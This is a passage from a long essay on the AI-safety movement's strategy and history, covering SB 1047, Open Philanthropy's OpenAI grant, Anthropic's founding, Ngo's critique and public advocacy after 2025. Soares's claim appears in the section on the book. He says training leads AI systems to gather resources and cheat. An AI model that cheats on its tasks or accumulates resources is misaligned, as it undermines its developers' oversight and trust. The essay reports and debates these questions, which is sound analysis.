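The comparison is imperfect because other things changed that year. AI models had become more capable, and Congress had considered and dropped a ban on state AI laws. Newsom could also say he was following the report he had asked for, and Li's name was as useful to him for signing the second bill as it had been for vetoing the first.

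In September 2026 California adopted further AI laws with the companies' backing, including SB 813. As first proposed, that bill would have let the state approve independent organizations to certify that developers met safety standards. In an open letter, Hinton, Bengio and colleagues called it the best-designed model so far. Russell and Lessig also signed, so all four people who wrote the 2024 letter had now supported a bill that became law. Their standing had hardly changed in two years, but this time the companies backed the bill too.

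## Standing gained inside AI companies and what it did to the original goal

SB 1047 failed after most of the big AI companies opposed it, and its milder successors passed with support from at least some of them. Anyone who wanted such laws had good reason to want allies inside the companies. Many people who feared extinction from AI had reached that conclusion long before. From about 2010 they invested in AI companies, sat on their boards, took jobs in them and eventually founded one. They reasoned that whoever built the first very powerful AI would decide how much care to take, and that bloggers would have no say. The obvious danger was that they would hasten what they feared.

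### The OpenAI grant

DeepMind, the first of the modern AI companies, got some of its early money from supporters of the Singularity Institute. Landau-Taylor (2025) recounts in *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers* that Peter Thiel, DeepMind's first investor, was a donor to the institute and met DeepMind's founder at one of its events. Jaan Tallinn also invested early. Elon Musk and the researcher Ilya Sutskever signed the open letter that came out of the Puerto Rico conference, and months later, in 2015, they were among the co-founders of OpenAI.

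Open Philanthropy's $30 million grant to OpenAI in 2017 was a more deliberate attempt to gain influence. OpenAI, then still a non-profit, was to receive $10 million a year for three years. In return, Holden Karnofsky joined its board and, with one other director, oversaw its work on safety and governance. Open Philanthropy (2017) thought the money would probably do some good by itself, but the case for the grant depended on the partnership and the chance to influence how OpenAI handled safety. Good Ventures, Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna's foundation, acknowledged in its own notice that most of OpenAI's work at the time was on advancing the state of the art.

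Open Philanthropy also disclosed that Karnofsky was engaged to Daniela Amodei and shared a house with her brother Dario and with Paul Christiano, both of whom worked at OpenAI and advised Open Philanthropy. In 2012 Karnofsky had counted the Singularity Institute's lack of impressive supporters against it. OpenAI had many such supporters, but some of the people best placed to advise him on whether it deserved a grant worked there and lived with him.

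The blogger Ben Hoffman argued in *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive* (2017) that if Open Philanthropy's grant was too small to matter much to OpenAI, then OpenAI must have wanted something else from the deal, namely a prominent safety funder's approval. By his count, the grant was larger than all of Open Philanthropy's other AI safety grants combined. In October 2017, Open Philanthropy recommended $3.75 million over three years for MIRI, the former Singularity Institute (Open Philanthropy, *Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, 2017). OpenAI, a company that mostly advanced AI, was therefore getting eight times as much as MIRI, the group that had first raised the alarm.

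One defender of the grant later gave essentially no weight to the idea that OpenAI would not have started without it. In this account, Sam Altman did not urgently need the money and was offering Open Philanthropy a chance to join in. This is a fair answer to the charge that Open Philanthropy created OpenAI, but it strengthens Hoffman's point, because the less OpenAI needed the money, the more of its gain must have been the association with Open Philanthropy. Karnofsky has since agreed that faster progress in AI is bad, other things being equal, because it leaves less time to prepare, but he thinks OpenAI also did some good and set important precedents.

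It is hard to say what the board seat achieved. The grant's defender said that Karnofsky had encouraged OpenAI's leaders to spend time on safety and governance, and that one director's influence is hard to prove. Karnofsky left the board in 2021, and Helen Toner, who had once worked for him, took his seat. In November 2023 she voted to dismiss Altman, the most forceful use a director could make of the seat. The board's formal power to dismiss him could not withstand opposition from nearly all of his employees, so he returned as chief executive and Toner lost her seat.

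### Anthropic and the prestige of building AI

Karnofsky had resigned because of a conflict of interest. In 2021 Daniela Amodei, by then his wife, and her brother Dario had left OpenAI with several colleagues to found a rival, Anthropic, citing AI safety. The case for such a company is that researchers can study the dangers of the most capable models only if they have access to them, and that a careful company at the front of the field can set an example that regulators may turn into rules. Founders also have more control over what a company does than a board member, who can only object.

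Anthropic also changed the status of people who worried about AI. In 2010 they were an odd group on the internet. About a decade later they could take a very well-paid job at one of the most admired companies in technology and still describe it as safety work. Ngo, who worked as a researcher at DeepMind and then OpenAI, has described Anthropic as implicitly the cultural, financial and leadership centre of effective altruism. Researchers elsewhere were drawn to the companies too. One told Transformer that without access to the companies' models, "it feels like the work you're doing is less relevant".

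Some effective altruists found this bewildering. One forum user thought speeding up AI was about the worst thing a person could do, yet kept meeting people at the movement's events who did it for a living. The user asked why a community that gave people high status for doing good did not give them low status for doing harm.

### Ngo's charge

In 2026 Richard Ngo published a series of essays on where the alignment community had gone wrong. He describes the community's plan as advancing alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend) faster than capabilities (what the systems can do). In *What just happened?*, Ngo (2026) argues that the community did the reverse, and that several of its members became powerful in the process. He calls this "pessimization", meaning people's tendency to produce the opposite of what they say they want.

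His main example is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare a model's answers, a second model learns to predict which answers they prefer, and developers then train the first model to produce answers that the second scores highly. Christiano and others developed the method as a first step towards supervising AI systems more capable than people. It also turned programs that continued text into assistants that did what users asked, which made them much easier to sell.

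Ngo traces the same pattern through three companies. At OpenAI, Dario Amodei led the effort to train GPT-3 on 10,000 specialized chips, partly on the grounds that safety researchers needed stronger models to study. According to the journalist Karen Hao, he said in 2019 that he wanted a model strong enough to have a meaningful conversation about human values. John Schulman, who, like Amodei, had helped to write "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", later worked on WebGPT, a model that could look things up online. He presented it as alignment work because a model that can check facts might be more honest, and several safety-minded researchers joined him. WebGPT led directly to ChatGPT, which one researcher from that time described to Ngo as "WebGPT minus the Web".

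DeepMind's leaders had paid little attention to language models until Geoffrey Irving arrived from OpenAI, where he had worked on safety, and told them they were falling behind. In 2020 he and Jack Rae started DeepMind's first large language model. Irving then led work on Sparrow, a chatbot that his team presented as alignment research and that Ngo considers important for Google's later Gemini models. In its first paper, Anthropic proposed training an assistant to be helpful, honest and harmless. Ngo objects that Anthropic had no assistant to make safer, so its researchers had to invent one before they could align it.

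Ngo blames a style of argument as well as ambition. Almost any project can look useful if its defender gets to choose what would have happened without it. For example, people worried about an "overhang", in which chips and money pile up while researchers hold back, and progress might later come in one sudden, dangerous jump. On that view, it is safer to make some of the progress now. But this argument holds only if something else stays scarce and limits the pace later. Ngo points out that different safety advocates found reasons to speed up research, investment, public understanding and even visas for AI researchers, each assuming that some other shortage would remain.

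His second explanation is that nobody wanted to offend the powerful. He finds no public criticism of OpenAI from Christiano during his time there, and admits that he did no better. He joined OpenAI largely for the money, the prestige and the closeness to power. He also discovered that he had once strongly downvoted a LessWrong post about the community's reluctance to criticize AI companies, and thinks he did so because he feared alienating OpenAI. These admissions are unusually good evidence for one part of his case, since people rarely invent unflattering things about themselves. They are weaker evidence about Amodei or Irving, whose motives he has to infer.

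Ngo is confident only that people who tend to achieve the opposite of their stated goal shouldn't have great power, and that a community that never holds them to account shouldn't either. He does not claim to know that faster AI progress has been bad for the world. He wants researchers to state in advance which beliefs their decisions rest on, and to admit publicly when those beliefs prove wrong.

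### Whether it would have happened anyway

Some readers thought Ngo had overlooked a simpler explanation, that capabilities were much easier to advance than alignment, especially while models were weak. A more capable model does better on tests and attracts customers, so its makers find out quickly whether they have succeeded, but researchers can't test a method for controlling systems that don't exist yet. If a community puts equal effort into both, capabilities will advance faster even if everyone in it is sincere. On this view, it isn't clear that anyone made a mistake, because there may have been no better route.

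Few people said publicly that the plan was failing. Difficulty alone doesn't explain their silence, though employees have ordinary reasons to keep quiet about their employers. The alternatives were not obviously better. Wei Dai, a long-standing critic of MIRI, pointed to MIRI's own early plan to build a friendly AI first, so people outside the companies hadn't simply stayed out of the race.

Christiano, responding about his own role, thinks ChatGPT would have had much the same effect if OpenAI had trained it on examples of good dialogue instead of using RLHF. Ngo replies that OpenAI's raters preferred the answers of a small model trained with RLHF to those of a GPT-3 model more than 100 times its size. Beth Barnes, another safety researcher, thinks this result probably overstates the benefit of RLHF, because the small model was trained on the raters' own preferences.

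The head of Anthropic's scalable oversight team, who signs as Sam, gave the most detailed reply under *What just happened?* He agreed that alignment research had made AI more profitable, and thought this was unavoidable because many of the faults that annoy customers are alignment faults. But he thought Ngo had assumed without argument that the benefits were close to zero. He said current models could do a lot of damage but mostly don't. They usually reason in plain language people can read and monitor. They are also fairly useful for work that can't be scored automatically, such as investigating why another model misbehaved. Ngo accepted that much had gone better than people expected, but put most of it down to luck.

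Some researchers have become much less worried. According to Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved*, David Dalrymple, a programme director at a British government research agency, cut his estimate of the chance of extinction from AI from 40–50% to 5–8% in January. His new figure assumes no further progress on alignment. If he is right, the research of the past decade might have been worth some acceleration of AI development, although his estimate doesn't show how much of the improvement came from research and how much from luck. The article is less reassuring and describes some of the biggest problems as far from solved.

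The remaining defence concerns Anthropic in particular. The argument is that somebody was going to lead the field, and Anthropic is better than whoever would have taken its place because it does more safety research and would be more likely to support a pause. Whether its presence lowers the overall risk also depends on how much an extra competitor makes everybody hurry, as some invented figures show. Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 20% when only careless companies compete. A careful company joins them, with a one in three chance of building the decisive system, and would halve the risk if it did. That alone would bring the overall risk down to about 16.7%. If the extra hurry adds 2 points to the risk whoever wins, the total is 18.7% and the careful company has helped. If it adds 5 points, the total is 21.7% and everyone would have been safer without it. Nobody has measured how much risk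 the hurry adds, and the people best placed to estimate it mostly work for the companies.

### Warnings as recruitment and as advertising

Landau-Taylor made a harsher version of the charge in Palladium a year before Ngo. He does not expect superintelligence soon, so he judged the doomers by their own aims rather than accusing them of bringing disaster closer. He argued that they had inspired people to build superhuman AI by telling software entrepreneurs for years that it was possible and would be supremely powerful, and that they had also supplied many of the researchers. From 2015, he writes, leaders of AI companies came to effective altruism conferences to speak and recruit, with the full backing of the movement's leaders, and prominent doomers did not begin to speak publicly against these companies until 2022.

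He also claims that people foresaw this. In 2013 he asked two leading figures in the movement, one of them the head of MIRI at the time, whether their warnings might start an arms race. He recalls that both knew the argument and found it entirely plausible, but neither explained why the benefits would outweigh the harm. He expects the same to happen with governments. If the doomers persuade Washington that AI decides the future of humanity, he predicts, it will fund military AI research, probably with many of the same researchers.

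Landau-Taylor's account shows how close the doomers were to the founding of these companies, but not how much difference they made. Neural networks began to beat other methods at recognizing images in 2012, for reasons unrelated to the doomers' warnings, and Google and Facebook were soon hiring people who understood them. With that much money available, DeepMind might have found other investors. The doomers may have brought the present boom forward by several years or a few months.

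Other critics, including the AI researcher Gary Marcus and Casey Mock, who works on technology policy, have claimed that the companies' own warnings served as advertising for AI. Techdirt's *The AI Doomers' Playbook* made the point earlier about Altman, who had called the move to a world with superintelligence perhaps the most important, hopeful and scary project in human history. It borrowed the line "The paranoia is the marketing." Salon's *AI doomers have warned of the tech-pocalypse* (2024) complained that some of those who warned of extinction were among the industry's biggest champions.

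A warning can work as an advertisement even if the speaker means every word, so Altman's sincerity doesn't settle whether the critics are right. If they are, the advertisement probably worked better on investors and engineers than on customers. A business that wants software to answer its customers' emails gains little from hearing that later systems might kill everyone, but an investor or a talented young engineer may well be attracted by the thought that nothing else matters as much. The history of DeepMind and OpenAI fits this version of the charge fairly well.

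### How status can part from results

A person who warns about AI can usually see how many people are listening but not how much those listeners change their minds, so audience size can be a misleading measure of influence. Suppose one speaker says plainly that AI may well kill everyone and that companies should stop building it. Only 10% of the public hears her, because most editors and event organizers find her alarming, but those who do hear her raise their estimate of the danger by 20 percentage points. Another speaker says that AI brings great opportunities and some challenges that deserve attention. He reaches 50% of the public and raises their estimate by 2 points.

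| | Share who hear it | Shift among hearers | Average shift in the public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain message | 10% | 20 points | 2 points |
| Softened message | 50% | 2 points | 1 point |

The second speaker looks five times as successful as the first but has done half as much. He will also get the invitations, the grants and the younger colleagues who want to learn how he does it. None of this requires cynicism, since he can see his audience growing but can't measure what is in the last column. With different numbers the softened message would win, and here it would tie if it moved people by 4 points instead of 2. But the first column is easy to observe and the others aren't, so a movement that rewards what it can see will drift towards softer messages whether or not they work.

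The same thing happens with research. Jan Kulveit, who leads a small alignment group in Prague, replied to Ngo that people get almost no credit for steps they don't take. In early 2023 his group discussed several ways to get more out of language models, such as giving them space to write out their reasoning. These looked like easy gains in capability, so the group published nothing about them and continued its theoretical work. It then had trouble keeping staff and raising money, though its funding has since improved. Kulveit thinks that if the group had pursued those ideas, it might have grown and its members might have become richer and better known.

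Ngo answers that a community able to reward restraint would do better in the long run, even if it stayed small. But anyone can claim to have held back a brilliant idea. One reader suggested publishing such ideas in scrambled form and revealing them once someone else had announced them. Others doubted this would prove much, since having an idea is usually a small part of making it work.

Kulveit also pointed out that many people Ngo admires for their integrity first gained status by doing what he warns against. An employee who leaves an AI company and speaks out gets attention because they worked there. Someone with better judgement who refused the job would probably never have got that attention.

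### Keeping standing in reserve

Kulveit's observation is also the best argument for patience. The second speaker might be softening his message now to be heard later, when it matters more. The researcher Carl Shulman makes a similar argument about pausing AI development. He thinks a pause would do much more good later, and that a voluntary pause now might use up the chance for a later one.

With the invented numbers above, patience looks very good at first. If the second speaker one day gives the plain message to the 50% he reaches, and it moves them by 20 points, the average shifts by 10 points. He would need only a 10% chance of ever doing so to match the first speaker's result.

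But the later speech may not have that effect. Hinton's alarm in 2023 was persuasive partly because he really had changed his mind. A speaker who reveals that he held the alarming view all along is admitting that he misled his listeners for years, and they may wonder what else he is keeping back. If they move by only 5 points, he needs a 40% chance of speaking out to break even, and each promotion gives him more to lose by doing it. By then his friends and colleagues will be people who like the soft version, and he may have come to believe it himself. Kulveit thinks this change of belief is the usual outcome. In his view, people's beliefs shift until the rewarding thing looks acceptable, so they seldom consciously decide to do harm for money, and intelligent people just produce better justifications.

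Waiting may not bring a more receptive audience. Landau-Taylor argues that American institutions have been getting worse at handling hard problems, so a delay of five or ten years could leave the decision to less competent people. It is hard to tell beforehand whether speaking at a given moment would be so early that it damages the speaker's reputation or so late that it may achieve nothing. People who choose to wait can reduce some of this risk by writing down now, and preferably publishing, what would make them speak. This resembles what Ngo asks of researchers, but a published promise to speak out against an employer may hurt one's career.

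### Cautious funders

Organizations protect their standing, as individuals do. Some time after Altman's return to OpenAI, Oliver Habryka, who runs the organization behind LessWrong, complained that Open Philanthropy would no longer support people who might embarrass it. He listed many of the people he credited with shaping the field, including Bostrom, Yudkowsky and Robin Hanson, and thought that almost none of them could still get its money for the work they considered most important. By his account, Open Philanthropy never told anyone to avoid controversy, but it gave less and less to applicants who didn't work out that they should.

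Habryka called parts of this speculative, and he had a stake in the matter because his own organization was among those he said could not get funding. He thought Shulman and Christiano could probably still get grants, though Christiano had been avoiding the funder's money because of a conflict of interest. Another forum user doubted that there was a blacklist, arguing that the field was small and that Open Philanthropy made few technical grants of any kind. Habryka replied that it still spent about $50 million a year on technical work, and far more than anyone else on the field as a whole.

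Open Philanthropy's public explanation was that it was withdrawing from some cause areas. Habryka considered this misleading, because he believed that an organization with the wrong associations would lose support for all its work, even in areas the funder still backed. A second critic, more tolerant of politics than Habryka, said that the funder had also tried to restrain people who wanted to explain the danger of AI bluntly to policymakers. This critic expected the funder to answer that those people were too inexperienced and the possible damage too great. That would be a respectable reason, since a clumsy meeting can make a legislator unwilling to meet anyone who comes afterwards. The critic's sharper complaint was that the caution hadn't worked, because many journalists and officials distrusted Open Philanthropy anyway.

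The critic also doubted that the 2023 extinction statement would have appeared if Dan Hendrycks had been closer to the funder's circle, where people would have expected him to defend his plan in a long document first. But Open Philanthropy did fund the Center for AI Safety, so taking its money evidently didn't prevent a group from making a very blunt statement. A funder's caution may also affect the groups it supports less than the people who never apply because they expect to be rejected, and nobody knows how many such people there are.

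In 2024 Euan McLean published interviews with 17 AI safety experts about the mistakes their field had made. Some thought it had relied too much on abstract argument and kept too much to itself. Others said it had put people off with strange or extreme views, or had been wrong to support the leading AI companies. A movement can easily make these last two mistakes at once, by paying little attention to what strangers think of it while taking great care never to annoy the companies where its friends work. The remedies still seem opposed, since one is to pay more attention to how the field looks and the other is to defer less to powerful friends.

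## Taking the case to the public, 2025–2026

By the summer of 2025, eminent people had been warning for two years that AI could cause human extinction, and no government had stopped or slowed the training of more powerful models. SB 1047, written so that legislators could support it without believing in that risk, had been vetoed. Some of the people most worried about extinction decided they had spent too much effort trying to look respectable to officials and executives.

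The change was sharpest at MIRI, the former Singularity Institute, whose leaders had for decades treated public persuasion as a distraction, according to Transformer. Its president, Nate Soares, worked for about ten years on the technical problem of making AI systems keep following human intentions once they are smarter than their makers, then gave up on that approach and wrote a book for general readers with Eliezer Yudkowsky. In a 2026 interview with the Brazilian magazine Exame, *'Se eu estiver certo, não haverá sobreviventes'*, he proposed a political solution in which the United States and China would treat advanced AI chips like fissile material, with known locations and international monitoring.

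### Plain speaking and moderation

About two and a half months before the book came out, Soares published *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*. He urged people who worry about AI, including those who work in policy, to say what they actually believe. He thinks an advocate who sounds ashamed of mentioning extinction invites listeners to treat it as shameful. He described a dinner with an elected official where he had encouraged the other guests to speak their minds. Their boldest suggestion was that future AI might help Iran produce nuclear material. The official replied that superintelligence might wipe everyone out, and that this could start in as little as three years.

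Soares uses "courage" to describe what a speaker says rather than the tone they use. A speaker can be polite to a senator, accept that the senator may disagree, and still name extinction as the main problem. His examples of cowardice include telling officials that terrorists might use AI to make bioweapons when the speaker is really worried about superintelligence.

SB 1047 was mild by this standard. Soares had advised its drafters to be much more explicit about extinction. One drafter, a friend of his, concluded from the veto that the bill had been slightly too controversial, but Soares thought it had been too mild, because politicians such as Ted Cruz and J. D. Vance were still talking about AI regulation as a burden on an ordinary industry. He argued that someone who really expected everyone to die would hardly ask for annual reports, and that people notice the mismatch. He admits that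 the veto fits both explanations.

Soares's better evidence is how people responded when he and Yudkowsky asked them to endorse the book. Of about seven national security professionals, five praised it strongly, one gave a qualified statement and one had no time. Almost everyone they reached through a loose personal connection, such as the former Federal Reserve chair Ben Bernanke, also took the subject seriously. But Soares reports that most elected officials and most people working in AI declined to comment, and that emails to celebrities they didn't know got few replies. The national security sample is also so small that, even if he had picked it at random, five out of seven would be compatible with a true rate of strong praise anywhere from about 30% to 96%.

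Some of the praise for the book commits the speaker to very little and could come from someone who put the risk of extinction at 2%. *Isn't it smarter to avoid talking about extinction?*, on the book's website, quotes Suzanne Spaulding, a former Homeland Security official, as saying that the book raised "an incredibly serious issue".

The SB 1047 drafter was impressed by the endorsements, but pointed out that plain speaking might have failed in 2023 even if it worked in 2025. Soares's own advice gives a reason to think so. He tells advocates to ask dismissive listeners what they know that the Nobel laureates, the heads of AI companies and the most cited researchers don't, which nobody could have asked in 2010. Advocates who follow this advice rely on the credibility of other people, some of whom gained it by being cautious.

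Readers also objected to Soares's advice on how to voice concerns. An audio version of the post preserves an earlier wording that recommended sharing them "as if they're obvious and sensible". One reader replied that people find it annoying when a speaker treats a contentious claim as obvious, and may feel unable to disagree. In the current text, Soares instead advises speakers to remember how straightforward and widely supported the main points are.

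Buck Shlegeris, who runs the safety non-profit Redwood Research, defended the other approach in *An epistemic advantage of working as a moderate*. He uses "radicals" for people who campaign for costly restrictions on AI, such as MIRI and the protest group PauseAI, and "moderates" for people like himself who try to persuade AI companies to adopt fairly cheap safety measures. He argues that moderate work is better for a person's thinking because company staff know the technology well, notice bad arguments and think less of whoever makes them. Campaigners, he says, mostly address people who can't spot a bad argument, and spend their days thinking about what will catch those people's attention. Moderates also make specific requests, so they can see whether anyone acts on them.

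Shlegeris didn't claim that this made the moderates' strategy right. He conceded that moderates can become too friendly to the companies, and he thinks working at one carries substantial risks to a person's judgement.

Yudkowsky replied by criticizing the moderates' past estimates. People around Open Philanthropy had given a median date of about 2050 for human-level AI, and one of them, Joseph Carlsmith, had estimated a 5% risk of catastrophe. Yudkowsky thought they had reached these figures because the figures sounded reasonable to their friends. But he misdescribed one of Carlsmith's assumptions, and he accepted the correction when other readers pointed this out. The exchange rather supports Shlegeris, since a general audience would have been unlikely to notice the mistake. Another reader pointed out that moderate beliefs are different from moderate strategies, since someone who thinks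 AI will probably kill everyone can still work on persuading a company to improve its monitoring.

An informed audience is most useful for catching errors it has no reason to share. Engineers at an AI company will quickly correct a false claim about how training works, but they are less likely to challenge the assumption that their company should exist. Shlegeris's argument is therefore stronger on technical questions than on whether anyone should be building superintelligence. Soares's evidence has a similar weakness, because it comes from people who agreed to look at his book. Neither man offers a fairer test, such as randomly assigning similar legislative aides to hear either the plain case or the mild one and checking months later what they had done.

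### The reaction to GPT-5

In August 2025, a few weeks before the book appeared, OpenAI released GPT-5. Sam Altman had said it made him feel "useless relative to the AI". The model set records on some tests, but it had bugs, and OpenAI angered users by abruptly withdrawing its older models, a decision it soon reversed. Many people felt GPT-5 was a step backward in everyday use.

Two investors who had become White House advisers took the disappointment as evidence against the warnings. David Sacks, President Trump's AI czar, wrote that "the Doomer narratives were wrong". Sriram Krishnan, a senior policy adviser, said the notion of imminent artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do whatever people can, had been harmful and was "now effectively proven wrong". Fortune (2025) listed Sacks's reasons, starting with competition. He said the doomers had expected one leading model to improve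 so fast that it left all the others behind.

In his 2008 debate with Robin Hanson, Yudkowsky defended roughly the scenario in which one project pulls far ahead of the others, so the close race between companies counts against him. It is much weaker evidence against the argument for existential risk as a whole, because several companies could each build a system that nobody can control, and competition would give each of them less time to be careful.

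Krishnan's claim was about timing. Garrison Lovely interviewed 20 people who work on AI safety and governance for MIT Technology Review, and published the opening of the article in his newsletter, Obsolete, as *The Doomers Feel Undeterred*. Stuart Russell told him that the case "isn't about imminence", much as he had told Oren Etzioni in 2016. Most of the interviewees had moved their expected dates for AGI slightly later over the past year, and one thanked God for the extra time. But Helen Toner, the former OpenAI director, said that people had long expected AGI to be many decades away, and now mostly expected it in anywhere from a few years to 20.

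Most of the doomers had changed their minds a little in the direction Sacks and Krishnan wanted, which is a reasonable response to one disappointing product. Their continued commitment is not very informative, because Lovely had chosen some of the movement's biggest names, who were the least likely to give up.

Within about a year, the verdict "proven wrong" looked premature. In November 2026, Mother Jones reported that four researchers from METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, had spent 11 weeks at Anthropic. They concluded that AI development there was very roughly twice as fast as in previous years, mostly because AI models were helping. Daniel Kokotajlo, who led the scenario *AI 2027*, said it seemed that the intelligence explosion would happen in 2027 "after all". But Anthropic had redacted the most important evidence, and one sceptic complained that too much was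 missing. Faster progress is also not direct evidence of whether people can control the result.

In *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity*, Gary Marcus recounts how Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, resisted the use of the company's AI for mass surveillance and for drones with no human in the loop. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth rejected this and turned to Altman, who signed a contract that Marcus considers full of loopholes. Marcus suggests that Hegseth was so aggressive partly because people had kept telling Washington that this technology would decide history. This is only a guess about Hegseth's motives, but it suggests that Soares's strategy could backfire, because an official who believes superintelligence is possible may want to own it.

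### *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*

The book went on sale on 16 September 2025 and restates the main argument for existential risk. Soares told Exame that he thinks the danger arises in training. Companies train AI systems to solve hundreds of millions of hard problems, he said, and the systems pick up whatever tendencies help, including gathering resources and cheating.

He also gave a milder reading of the title, comparing it to saying that everyone will die if the bus goes over a cliff. A tree might catch the bus, he said, but sensible passengers stop the bus before they argue about the exact odds.

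In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer*, a post for the book's first anniversary, Yudkowsky, Soares and Duncan Sabien (2026) called the book an instant bestseller and listed praise from television host Whoopi Goldberg, former Trump strategist Steve Bannon, and Yoshua Bengio. Representative Brad Sherman had held up a copy in Congress that January. The book reached this audience even though AI professors had once ignored Yudkowsky and Soares's institute.

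The sales are weaker evidence of persuasion than they look. Soares had asked LessWrong readers to order early, because early orders help a book reach the bestseller lists, which attract reporters. Publishers commonly do this, but it means a place on a list partly reflects how well organized an author's existing supporters are. Soares said that some members of Congress had praised the book privately before publication, but that none had been willing to do so publicly.

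Some critics addressed the argument, while others addressed its presentation or the people making it. In *Humanity in the Age of AI*, El Louadi (2025) reassessed the reasoning in Yudkowsky and Soares's book and in *AI 2027*. He took both to claim that superintelligence will almost certainly destroy humanity or make it obsolete within a decade. But the book's title contains no date, so evidence that AI is progressing slowly would weaken *AI 2027* much more than the book.

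Geoffrey Hinton also addressed the claim itself, telling Lovely that he did not believe people like Yudkowsky who say that everyone will die if anyone builds such a system, because nobody can know that. He did not mention Yudkowsky's lack of a degree. Someone who shares his objection to that certainty could still want to stop such systems from being built.

Jeremy Williams, who writes about the environment, called the book's title hyperbolic in a November 2026 review and said the book had not been on his AI reading list. Prospect's *We're all going to die, but not from AI* was more about who gets believed. Its writer thought that the technology industry had spent years promoting a myth of brilliant men whose inventions the rest of us can't understand, and that reporters had believed it. The writer also asked why the resignation of Jacob Coxon, a junior researcher at Anthropic, had drawn so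 much attention when Yudkowsky and Soares had said the same things a year earlier. That is a fair question about the press, but the essay's claims about the industry's myths, even if true, don't show whether people can control superintelligence.

### An evening at Harvard

Soares took the book on tour, and in March 2026 he and Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist, measured the effect of one event on its audience. They describe the results in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*. Soares spoke for about 13 minutes. Kestin then questioned him for about 35 minutes, raising counterarguments he had collected beforehand, and the audience asked questions for another 13 minutes. About 180 people attended, and 89 of them answered the same survey before and after.

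Of the 89 respondents, 54 didn't change their estimate of the chance that AI will cause extinction or something similarly bad. The average estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. The median rose from 50% to 70%, but this overstates how persuasive the evening was. Respondents chose from seven ranges, so the median could only jump from the middle of one range (40–60%) to the middle of the next (60–80%).

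The effect depended heavily on how much people already knew about the subject. One respondent, who had heard nothing about it, does not appear below.

| Earlier exposure to the arguments | People | Raised estimate | No change | Lowered estimate | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 40% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 52% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 75% | 3% | +3 points |
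| Expert, by their own description | 10 | 0% | 80% | 20% | −4 points |

Only two of the ten experts changed their views, so the last row is very weak evidence. The rest of the table favors Soares, since none of the near-newcomers who heard the blunt version became less worried. But it also fits Shlegeris's concern, because the talk was most persuasive to the people least able to check it.

The audience had chosen to spend an evening on a book called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Before the talk, 93% of them already agreed with the Center for AI Safety's extinction statement, compared with about 40% of Harvard undergraduates in a 2024 survey. The same talk might annoy people who had not chosen to come. Self-selection explains less of the change in answers during the evening, but that change has other possible causes. Some people may have felt they ought to give a higher number after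 the talk, although the survey was anonymous. No comparison group heard a milder talk or a critic of the book, and nobody surveyed the audience again a month later. Soares also gave the talk and co-wrote the paper, which he and Kestin disclosed.

### The superintelligence statement

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published another short statement. Its signers wanted a ban on developing superintelligence until there was broad scientific agreement that it could be safe and controllable, and strong public support for building it. Hinton and Bengio signed, as did Prince Harry, Steve Bannon and Susan Rice, President Obama's former national security adviser. Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *AI #139* that he had signed too, and summarized the statement as a call for nobody to build superintelligence under anything like present conditions. He also noted some pushback.

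The new statement asked for much more than the 2023 one, which had named a priority but no policy. It also lacked some of the most useful signatories from 2023. Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis had all signed the earlier statement but did not sign the new one, which called for a ban on what their companies were trying to build.

Bannon and Rice know no more about neural networks than most newspaper readers, so their signatures should hardly change anyone's estimate of the danger. The signatures are better evidence about politics, because the two have few friends, funders or opinions in common. A Republican or a Democrat who might have dismissed the ban as the other side's idea would find a familiar name on the list. A prince's signature gets the statement into newspapers that don't usually cover AI. By late 2026 no government had adopted the ban.

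### Jobs, children and extinction

On a Saturday in March 2026, protesters from a campaign called Stop the AI Race gathered outside Anthropic's office in San Francisco, where Soares was among the speakers. Transformer put the crowd at between a few dozen and a couple of hundred, mostly men and nearly all white. One of the protesters' demands was that the heads of AI companies commit to a pause if everyone else did, a careful position that is hard to reduce to a slogan.

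Alex McCoy, who works on coalitions with the left at the advocacy group Humans First, thinks that talk of extinction will never draw large crowds to protests. He expects the protests that matter to be about jobs, surveillance, children and data centres, and to target the same unaccountable companies that worry AI safety researchers. He argues that Congress will pass AI legislation anyway, and that whoever has organized voters will decide what is in it.

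John Sherman, who runs the non-profit GuardRail Now, agrees. His main fear is extinction, but he thinks advocates "have to take side roads to get to the destination". He was a television producer in Baltimore who knew nothing about AI until he read Yudkowsky's 2023 article in TIME. Some of Yudkowsky's allies had expected the article to damage their credibility. Perhaps it did, but it also recruited Sherman, whom a technical paper would probably never have reached.

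The commentator Anton Leicht opposes building such a movement. He thinks AI safety's best assets are the credibility of its experts and the public's vague support for regulation, and that a badly run popular campaign could ruin both. Demands that attract supporters, such as a moratorium on data centres, don't necessarily make good policy. He also expects a movement that takes up everybody's grievances to stop campaigning about extinction.

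The best evidence on what moves the public comes from the Seismic Foundation, which favours the broad approach. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested 18 messages, three for each of six themes, with 1,063 Americans. Each person saw 15 sets of four messages and picked the most and least compelling in each set. Messages about jobs scored highest, and those about children also did well. Weapons of mass destruction came somewhere in the middle, and existential risk came last.

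This method only ranks messages against each other. A message can finish last and still persuade many people, and nobody checked whether respondents signed a petition or called a politician afterwards. Each theme had only three messages, and a single line about an AI therapist pulled the average for mental health down a long way. Trippenbach and colleagues say in their abstract that existential risk performed worst in every demographic group, but in their results it came fourth out of six among people aged 18 to 24.

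They also cite polls in which around 60% of people say they are concerned about losing control of AI, about the same as the share worried about its effect on relationships (60%) or jobs (57%). Many people apparently believe there is a danger but don't see what it has to do with them. This evidence supports McCoy and Sherman's view that jobs and children are a better way to start the conversation, but it can't show whether people who come for those subjects will later do anything about extinction.

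Leicht's fear is about that later stage, and invented figures show how it could come true. Suppose a narrow campaign has a 10% chance of getting a law passed, and any such law has an 80% chance of dealing with loss of control. The campaign then has an 8% chance of getting what it wants. A broad coalition might raise the chance of a law to 40%, but if only 15% of the laws it could win would deal with loss of control, its chance is 6%. That share would have to be 20% for the coalition to match the narrow campaign.

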